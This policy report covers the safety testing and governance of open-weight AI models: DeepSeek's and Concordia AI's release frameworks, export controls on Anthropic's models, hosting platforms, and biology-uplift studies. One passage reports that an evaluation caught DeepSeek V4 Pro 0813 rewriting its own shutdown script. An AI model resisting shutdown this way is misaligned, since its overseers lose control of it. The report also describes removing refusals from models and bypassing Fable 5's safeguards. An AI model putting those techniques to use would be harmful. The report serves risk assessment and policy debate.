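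DeepSeek assigns each model a separate tier for each area of risk. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026), overall rankings don't affect the tier. DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest downloadable models and the leading closed ones. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of what follows.

| Tier | Ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
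|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish after its ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Analysis against red lines, strict safeguards, a test without service-level safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | No publication unless the analysis shows a documented safety margin below the red line |

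If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

The tiers partly account for the rising baseline, because a model that would raise it has to match or beat the strongest open-weight model, which puts it in L2 and triggers the analysis against red lines. L1 models skip that analysis, but by definition someone has already published a stronger model. DeepSeek also says it will record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of a release to risk. L3 is less of a barrier than it sounds, because open-weight models usually trail closed ones by months. If the closed frontier keeps moving, a capability that would be L3 today will become L2 even though it is no safer.

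TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will test every open-weight candidate without the filters that protect its hosted service, to reflect how other people could run the model. But switching off the filters leaves the model's refusals in place, because those are in the weights. None of the published accounts of the policy mentions removing the refusals or fine-tuning the model for harm. The evaluators also consider whether the model tends to use a dangerous capability. Rogue actors can change that tendency, so it is the wrong thing to measure on an unaltered model when assessing the risk from them.

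Leaving a model's refusals in place affects some test results more than others. The original gpt-oss refused none of OpenAI's hacking tasks, so its scores on them fairly measured its ability, but it scored zero on the questions about biological weapons because it refused to answer them. DeepSeek could avoid much of this problem by using harmless stand-in questions, but its tests would still not measure any abilities that further training could add.

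Outsiders will also find it hard to check the safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and invites outside experts when it sees a need. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, published in the business newspaper Yicai, 刘 (2026) questions whether companies will keep to such self-imposed rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek does promise to publish a summary of its test results and its reasons for releasing each model, which critics could examine.

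### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, worked with Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models, on a framework for open-weight models. They propose that developers judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could extract from it through fine-tuning. They call tests under hostile fine-tuning necessary before an open release, and want auditors to have full access to the weights. The testing they propose is closer to OpenAI's study than to DeepSeek's test without filters.

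One of the assessment's four dimensions is the enabling capability, meaning the ability that an attacker can extract from the model. Another is the deployment environment, meaning where people will use the model and under what controls. With published weights, that could be anywhere from a hospital to a criminal's own server.

The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and attackers with resources comparable to a model developer's. Copies stripped of their refusals spread from one group to the next, so a model developer can't rely on the difficulty of removing refusals as protection against amateurs.

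Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) had already used these three dimensions. The fourth, societal resilience, is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through quick software updates or checks on DNA orders. A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together create more risk than society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to release this year could therefore become acceptable next year, once defenders have fixed the flaws it can exploit.

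It makes sense to include resilience, but it varies between countries, and released weights spread across borders. A model might do little damage where hospitals update their software every week and a lot where they can't afford to. Developers who assess only their own country will underestimate the harm elsewhere, but if they use the least prepared country as the standard, very few strong models will pass. Open release can also improve resilience by giving defenders a model to adapt and run on their own systems, though Tse and colleagues accept that it is uncertain whether defenders would benefit faster than attackers.

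They set lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because hosting removes part of the risk. If a provider's filters and account bans stop nine in ten attempts at misuse that would otherwise succeed, publishing the same weights would allow ten times as many successes from the same number of attempts, and more people would try.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. In the green zone, even maliciously fine-tuned copies pose a broadly acceptable risk, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by giving access to vetted researchers or offering a hosted service while it assesses the weights. A model that crosses a red line is in the red zone, and the developer suspends its release. Because the baseline rises, developers should periodically review whether a series of small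 increases has changed the appropriate threshold.

They recommend an overall judgment rather than a formula for combining the four dimensions. This avoids false precision, since nobody can measure a country's resilience on the same scale as a model's biology score. But it also means two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer that wanted to publish its model could probably find a way to argue for the green zone.

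### One model under the three approaches

Suppose a company's new model scores 60 on a hacking test with its refusals removed. With its refusals in place, it declines 90% of the tasks and scores only 6. The strongest open-weight model scores 52 on the test, and the best closed model scores 75. In biology, the new model scores 40 without its refusals, while the strongest open-weight model scores 45.

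| Approach | Hacking score used | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss study | 60, or more after extra training | Depends on whether the altered model reaches High; the 8-point advance over open models counts against release |
| DeepSeek's policy | 60 if the refusals don't affect the test | L2 for hacking and L1 for biology; release possible with committee approval |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework | 60, or more after extra training | Probably yellow, with staged access while defenders prepare; red if it crosses a red line |

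The company can't publish weights for biology alone, so it has to base the decision on the hacking result under all three approaches. If DeepSeek's evaluators left the refusals on and used tasks that the model declines, they would record 6 rather than 60. The model would drop to L1, and DeepSeek could publish it without an analysis against red lines.

Now suppose the company waits six months, and in that time someone else publishes an open-weight model that scores 65. The company's unchanged model would no longer advance what people can download, so DeepSeek's policy would place it in L1. Under Tse's framework, its rating would depend more on what defenders had done in the meantime. It might have moved to green if they had fixed most of the flaws that a model of this strength can find. Otherwise it could still be yellow, although restricting it would now achieve less.

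If the model had instead scored 78, above the best closed model, DeepSeek's policy would have been the clearest of the three. The model would have been classed as L3, and the company would have had to withhold the weights unless it could document a safety margin. Tse and colleagues would have called for their most intensive testing, including an outside audit, but the release decision would still have depended on the red lines.

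### How many developers have published such tests

OpenAI's gpt-oss study is the only study of this kind by a developer that is easy to find. A survey of the field revised in August 2026 identifies only gpt-oss. A commentary from July 2026 reports no known examples, so it either missed OpenAI's study or applied a stricter standard. Tse and colleagues, whose framework cites documents from as late as September 2026, also use the gpt-oss study as their example of altering a model to measure its worst case. Other developers may run such tests privately.

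Judging by what is public, Z.AI's recent release of GLM-5.3 falls short of the framework the company helped to write. Tse and colleagues present the delayed publication of the model's weights as an example of staged release, but they don't report results for a version with its refusals removed.

DeepSeek commissioned an outside evaluation of its open-weight model V4 Pro 0813, but it came too late to inform the release. The company released the model on August 13, and Concordia AI published its findings 104 days later, on November 25 (Faisal, 2026, *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*). Concordia AI tested the model as a black box, seeing only inputs and outputs and leaving the weights unaltered. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* states that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and that the fee did not depend on them.

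The evaluation did show how much a hosted service's protections can change a result. In scripted tests of whether the model would resist being switched off, it rewrote its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. These tests measured control over the model rather than misuse, but anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the guardrails.

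Cost may partly explain why so few of these studies exist. OpenAI assumed an attacker with more than a million dollars for computing, and even OpenAI lacked the capacity to give the rival models the same treatment. A small company could hardly do as much for every release. It could still afford the simpler half of the test, removing the refusals and measuring what the model can do, since amateurs already remove refusals on modest budgets.

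## What governments and hosting platforms can restrict

Developers have so far mostly decided for themselves how to test a model and whether to publish its weights. Governments can intervene before a release, or when a company sends weights abroad or gives foreigners access to a model. Once weights are published, governments and hosting platforms can only limit how copies spread and punish people who misuse them.

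### Duties before release

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before offering it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

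Developers can decline to take part and publish their weights anyway, because the order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model dangerous only in biology would not qualify. The order does not treat open-weight models separately, although a month of government testing is most valuable for them because nobody can withdraw them after release.

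Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer new general-purpose models in the EU to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes its model's weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from most of the documentation duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The developer must then also test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

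The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that number is six times the weights in use for each token, times the number of training tokens. Many very large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. A model that used 32 billion weights per token and trained on 15 trillion tokens would need

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴

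calculations, less than a third of the threshold, however many weights it had in total. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, which matters because computing power is only a rough guide to danger.

As adopted in 2024, the Act let the Commission begin enforcing these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Act does not forbid open release of a model with systemic risk or specify tests of the model with its refusals removed. A recall would not remove copies that people already had. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) judged in *Beyond the Binary* that existing governance frameworks were not equipped for the risks of open-weight models.

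### How export law treats weights and access

Export controls restrict what people may send abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them for products with both civilian and military uses. The rules cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export.

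Export controls suit closed weights fairly well, since weights are files that one person can send to another. On January 13, 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that put export controls on the weights of certain closed models. As Gomes points out, the rule excluded published weights, so it didn't cover most open models. A developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign company could in principle have avoided the requirement by publishing them.

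Excluding open-weight models from the rule was inconsistent as a way to reduce risk, but a control on published weights would have been nearly impossible to enforce. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives this difficulty as the reason for the exclusion. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Some lawyers now describe it as rescinded and others as formally in place but unenforced, but in either case it does not restrict anyone.

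Access to a hosted model is harder to classify, because the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS held that using software over the internet, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill mainly targets Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, but IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* notes that the bill could also affect how BIS treats access to AI models. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported that it was still moving through Congress in late July.

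American rules also generally exempt published information and widely distributed software, partly to protect free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway. A government that wanted to license open releases would therefore probably face a constitutional challenge as well as practical difficulties.

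### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees and to foreigners inside the United States, except lawful permanent residents. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

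Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell a single company that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

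Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had acted after Amazon told them about the bypass its researchers had found in Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' very different accounts of what followed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He claimed the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

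Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, essentially asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all frontier model launches.

Weaker models found the same flaws in Anthropic's later tests, which supports the company's view that the bypass gave attackers little. The tests don't show whether Anthropic had turned down a reasonable request. The government's motives were also open to doubt. The government was already in a dispute with the company over military use of Anthropic's models, and it reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking ability. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

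On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter allowing a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The restriction on Fable 5 remained. Commerce removed the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic trained a filter against the reported technique. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 initially returned only to a set of American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

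Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. On June 26, another developer said it was limiting its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The scheme in the June 2 order was voluntary, but Commerce had just shut down a competitor's product, which gave other companies good reason to cooperate.

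### Whether the order was legal

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Lutnick relied partly on a rule against exports that could help military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. That rule would have suited a narrower order better, but he applied it to nationals of every country, including allies, and did not explain which military uses he had in mind. He also relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

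Neither provision settles whether answering a prompt is an export. The government would have to show that Anthropic "releases" its technology by letting someone use the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this "a considerable stretch", because users never see the weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if it reveals nothing about the technology.

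Commerce could respond that customers can use distillation to recover much of a model's ability from its answers, as Anthropic itself has warned. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which is translated into object code that computers can run. A skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make sharing a model's answers one. The analogy is good but imperfect, because distillation can be cheap and the law's drafters did not have it in mind.

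Rozenshtein considers a different theory, under which some of the models' answers could be controlled technology. An answer might qualify if it contained information needed to use already controlled equipment or software for cyberattacks. A ban on all foreign access would then depend on whether Anthropic's filters could reliably block such answers, which the two sides disputed. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not particular outputs, and did not identify any controlled item that the outputs would help someone use.

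Controlling only the weights would have been legally simpler but would have achieved little. It would mainly have affected foreign employees who work with the weights, including some who might have fixed the safeguards.

On June 23 an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the order a week later. Rozenshtein wants Congress to decide when the government may switch off a frontier model, with clear standards and a defined process. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent and fair law.

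### Why a recall works only for hosted models

The order worked as a recall. One letter to one company was enough to cut off every user's access to two models within hours, and 18 days later the government could let the models return. With stricter identity checks, a future order could spare American users, but hundreds of millions of people would then have to prove their nationality.

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights at launch, Commerce could still have ordered it to take the files down, and the company could have complied just as fast. But if people had downloaded Fable 5 at the same rate as gpt-oss-120b, which gets more than 3 million downloads a month, they would have made about 300,000 downloads in the three days before the letter arrived. The order could not have removed those copies, and the exemption for published information would also have been an obstacle to it.

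Kimi K2.7, a downloadable Chinese model, was one of the models that could reproduce the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. It remained available throughout the shutdown because a letter to Anthropic had no effect on it.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious candidate because the largest open-weight models need hardware that few people own. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS restrict who rents advanced chips from abroad, which might hinder a foreign gang that wanted to run a trillion-weight model thousands of times. It would do little about smaller models, or about attackers who rent hardware that American law does not reach.

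### What hosting platforms can do

A platform that distributes model files can delete them, require users to identify themselves before downloading, or ban people who upload dangerous versions. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, has used these powers sparingly against models whose safeguards have been removed. The news outlet Transformer reported in November that the site had hosted more than 6,500 models in July with tags indicating such removal, and that many were still there (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*).

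The figure of 6,500 is only a rough guide to the danger. Many of those models may be small or near-duplicates, and the count misses stripped models without such a tag. But a few uploaders advertised their models specifically for offensive hacking.

Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals doesn't automatically break this rule, because its maker may have designed it for another purpose. In early October the platform removed a version of a leading Chinese model that had been stripped of its refusals and that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks. The same uploader still offered other stripped models in November, including one available only to users who accepted certain conditions. Hugging Face did not respond when Transformer asked why it had removed that model but not others marketed the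 same way.

A rule based on purpose is easy to evade, since an uploader can keep the weights and delete the word "offensive" from the description. A ban on all models with refusals removed would be clearer, but it would also affect safety researchers, who need such models to measure what an attacker could do, and people who dislike unnecessary refusals. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told the publication Transformer that the tool only turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make such editing possible, said he felt torn.

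A platform could reasonably remove only the most capable models that have been stripped of their safeguards, since these add the most danger. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards anyway, but sees a difference between that and distributing the stripped models to everyone.

### Cloud hosts and inference providers

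Many people use open-weight models without downloading them. Inference providers run the models on their own hardware and sell access, while cloud companies rent out hardware where customers run their own copies. According to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were Chinese. Airbnb says it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers.

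An inference provider can add the same protections to an open-weight model that a developer adds to a closed one, and can refuse to host versions with the safeguards removed. A cloud company that only rents out hardware sees less of how a model is used, because the customer controls the software, but it can check the customer's identity and close the account after a complaint. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should recognise that companies providing access to models are often best placed to act.

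These protections depend on which provider the attacker chooses. If 19 of 20 providers screen requests for help with malware, an attacker can use the twentieth, and any new company with enough hardware can download the weights and start hosting the model. The developer of a closed model chooses every host, so it can require the same safeguards from all of them. Developers of open-weight models may have some influence through their licences. Moonshot and Alibaba have both sought a share of outside providers' revenue, and a licence that requires payment could also require filters, although it would only constrain companies that fear a lawsuit.

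Governments could make screening a legal duty for hosts in their territory, but the June 2 order does not. It does tell the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, whether they use a hosted model or a private copy. Prosecutors still have to identify the attacker, which is harder if the model ran on a private computer.

### The debate over banning Chinese models

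Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the American debate about restricting them is also about competition with China. The options range from a ban to simple disclosure. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List in 2025. The article says this would effectively block American access to their technology without a licence, although the list mainly restricts what others may send to the companies on it. In September 2026, Lawfare described proposals to hold companies liable for hosting Chinese models and reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent considered sanctions "on the table". Technology companies opposed broad restrictions in an open letter.

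The measures lawmakers have adopted or proposed are narrower. The table combines the defence law described in WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) with later proposals reported by AsiaOne and in Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

| Measure | Whom it would affect | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on DeepSeek and other AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | The Pentagon and its contractors | Law since December 2025, with case-by-case waivers |
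| Wider ban covering ten named Chinese companies and models derived from theirs | The Pentagon | In the Senate's defence bill, October 2026 |
| China FIREWALL Act | All federal agencies and companies selling them software | Introduced October 1, 2026 |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models in use | American companies | Under discussion, November 2026 |

No general ban on commercial use of Chinese models was in force as of October 2026. The disclosure plan is meant to discourage companies from using these models without angering Beijing or the industry. Officials would have companies post the disclosures on their websites, but Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, could not establish whether the idea was gaining support.

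Even a procurement ban is difficult to apply to weights that anyone can modify. Anysphere built Composer 2, a coding model for its programming tool Cursor, on a version of Kimi. The Senate's bill would cover such derivatives, including models fine-tuned, merged or distilled from a restricted one. Officials would still have to find out where a model came from, and its seller might not tell them.

These measures would do little to stop misuse, because criminals don't sell software to the Pentagon and won't disclose their models on a website. The measures aim mainly to keep American institutions from depending on Chinese technology and to protect their data. A full ban would make the files harder to find on American platforms but leave them available elsewhere, and law-abiding companies would give up far more than attackers. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to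 Open Weight Models* rejects a ban on either foreign or domestic open models, but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks, as should developers of closed models. That approach would address misuse more directly if it reached Chinese developers.

### Whether China will restrict releases

Unlike Washington, Beijing can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, July 2026) reported that officials had discussed limits on overseas access with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The officials wanted to protect national security and keep control of advanced technology, and models such as Mythos had increased their concern.

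Xi Jinping called for open source and openness in a speech that same month, but also for security and controllability. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) reads this as an unresolved tension rather than an unconditional endorsement of open weights. Open releases bring Chinese companies attention, investment and customers, and put pressure on American competitors' high prices. They also help companies that lack the chips to serve many users themselves.

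Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, because the authorities already monitor the Chinese internet closely. He thinks a serious cyberattack or a demonstration of AI-assisted work on a pathogen is more likely to change it. Even then, officials might demand filtered training data or stronger refusals instead of banning open releases. They may also believe they have time, since American companies with more advanced models will probably encounter new dangers first. That assumption would be risky if the first clear warning came from a Chinese model whose weights were already public.

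Companies may also withhold models for their own reasons. Alibaba kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed, probably to attract customers to its cloud business, then resumed publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek has since set its own conditions for release.

In August, Webster asked whether Beijing would accept the open release of a Chinese model as capable as Mythos. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and British tests later found its hacking ability comparable to that of Mythos 5. That was evidently not enough for Beijing to block the release, although officials may not have known how strong the model was. If Beijing restricted the next generation of models, it could still slow the spread of new capabilities considerably. Rogue actors would keep Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they would have to wait for other open-weight developers, such as Nvidia or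 Reflection AI in the United States, to publish something better.

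## The arguments for and against open release

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro let anyone with enough hardware run a model that hacks about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners. Critics and supporters of such releases mostly agree on what happens to published weights, but they disagree about how much danger a release adds and how much the world would lose if developers withheld their weights.

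### The case for withholding

The case for keeping the most capable models' weights private has five premises:

1. The model gives rogue actors substantial help that they couldn't easily get elsewhere.
2. People who download the weights can remove the safeguards.
3. The developer can't undo a release.
4. Withholding the weights delays rogue actors' access for long enough to matter.
5. The harm this delay prevents is greater than the benefits it costs.

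The conclusion follows only if all five hold. For instance, removing a model's refusals hardly matters if the model is too weak to be dangerous, and a long delay achieves little if attackers can get the same help from another model.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that researchers should measure the danger of open models against what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They propose six questions for each kind of misuse. The table shows roughly how they answered these questions in early 2024 for two examples.

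| Question | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Who would misuse the model, and how? | Hackers, from individuals to states | People targeting acquaintances or public figures |
| How large is the risk without open models? | Attackers already have automated tools | Photo editors and face-swapping tools already exist |
| What defences exist? | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own searches | Platforms can remove images, but the software is everywhere |
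| What do open models add? | No known case of attackers succeeding with one | Much easier images of specific people, with real victims |
| How easily can defenders respond? | Fairly easily, partly by using the same models | With difficulty, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
| What does the answer assume? | Defenders keep better tools and use them | Models already released will stay in circulation |

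They concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and considerable risk in the second. They also reviewed seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six had not fully answered the questions. None of those six could therefore show on its own that open models had increased the risk, though this didn't make the studies wrong.

The answer on software flaws is now out of date. Open-weight models have since become very good at hacking. Defenders have better tools only while closed models stay ahead and defenders can get access to them. Kapoor and colleagues expected the answers to change as models improved, which is one reason they wanted researchers to state their assumptions.

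They also acknowledge that the six questions can't settle whether to release a model, because the questions leave out the benefits of release and any unforeseen dangers.

### The trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of whether AI helps amateurs do laboratory biology found no clear effect. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They gave 77 participants internet access and the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off, and gave the other 76 only internet access. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on harmless versions of the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

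Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. A larger share of the AI group also reached each intermediate step, for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

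The trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from about 0.25 to 2.6. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. A tenfold improvement is therefore very unlikely for those users and models, but a modest one is quite plausible.

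The trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials. But an attacker may know more than these participants did. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts get more from AI because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how much AI would help someone with more training, such as a disgruntled graduate student.

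### Newer models and tests on a screen

AI helps novices much more when the work is entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, they also beat experts who worked without AI. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not making full use of them.

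The idea that AI can supply knowledge but not practical skill probably explains only part of the difference between the two studies. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the records of a task in Hong's trial in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and then join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which seemed to show how hard the practical work was. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Of the 29 people who used both the right pieces and the right method, 12 (41%) completed the task.

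The models had often given bad advice about which pieces to choose, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, but better advice would still have given more of the 60 a chance to succeed.

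Other recent results suggest that the trial understates what current models can do. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that the latest improvements were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risk. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that every model tested outperformed the median human expert. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, had already concluded that models could guide motivated users towards biological weapons. The trial is evidence against that conclusion for complete novices using mid-2025 models, but it is much weaker evidence against it for trained people using today's models.

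Repeating the trial with current models would help, but the results might again be out of date by the time they were published. Hong's trial ended in August 2025, and the researchers published the results in February 2026. In-depth studies often don't fit into companies' release schedules, as one of the people who ran the trial wrote for METR (2026).

### Real plots and attacks

Terrorists already use AI. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker listed more than 30 plots or attacks in which people had used AI as an operational assistant. These involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. One was the November 2025 explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi. An al-Qaeda-aligned group had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand, according to *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026). ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist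 use of conversational AI* describes the late August arrest in Montreal of a teenager who police allege used AI in possible planning for a school attack.

The tracker counts cases where attackers used AI, but it doesn't measure how much the AI helped them. Some of the attackers might have done just as much damage without it, so the 70 deaths are not a count of deaths caused by AI. Experts quoted in *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* point out that a would-be terrorist can fairly easily find bomb-making information elsewhere on the internet. But in Tech Against Terrorism's own tests, about a third of the models' responses gave more help than an ordinary search, which partly answers this objection. The convenience of AI may also matter to someone who would otherwise have given up.

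The New Delhi case is weak evidence for withholding weights, however, because ChatGPT is a closed service. It does support improving refusals and monitoring, which could be much better. CBS News reported in October that three in five models had failed Tech Against Terrorism's safety test (*Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*).

The Belfer Center paper on how a first major AI-enabled attack might happen ends with nine falsifiable predictions. If such an attack occurs, these predictions will help show whether people had been worrying about the right things.

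### Removable safeguards and permanent copies

Users can easily remove a model's refusals once its weights are released. Defenders of open release reply that closed models have similar weaknesses, but a company that hosts its model still has other safeguards. The better reply is that filtering the training data may keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, so that losing the refusals matters much less.

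A release is permanent, which many users consider an advantage. A laboratory with its own copy of a model can use the same version for as long as it likes. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire closed models, which prevents scientists from repeating earlier experiments. Customers of Fable 5 also lost access for 18 days when the US government intervened.

Because an open release cannot be undone, waiting is also more valuable when a model's abilities are new and poorly understood, but it has little value once people have used the model widely for a year.

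### Whether the delay is worth having

Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking ability by only several months, though developers can fix a lot of software in that time. The argument for withholding weights therefore applies only to models that are more capable than any that people can already download.

Gomes argues that restrictions can make things worse. If people can't get open models legally and have no supervised alternative, he expects them to turn to unofficial channels, foreign providers and smuggled hardware, where nobody can monitor what they do. He points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

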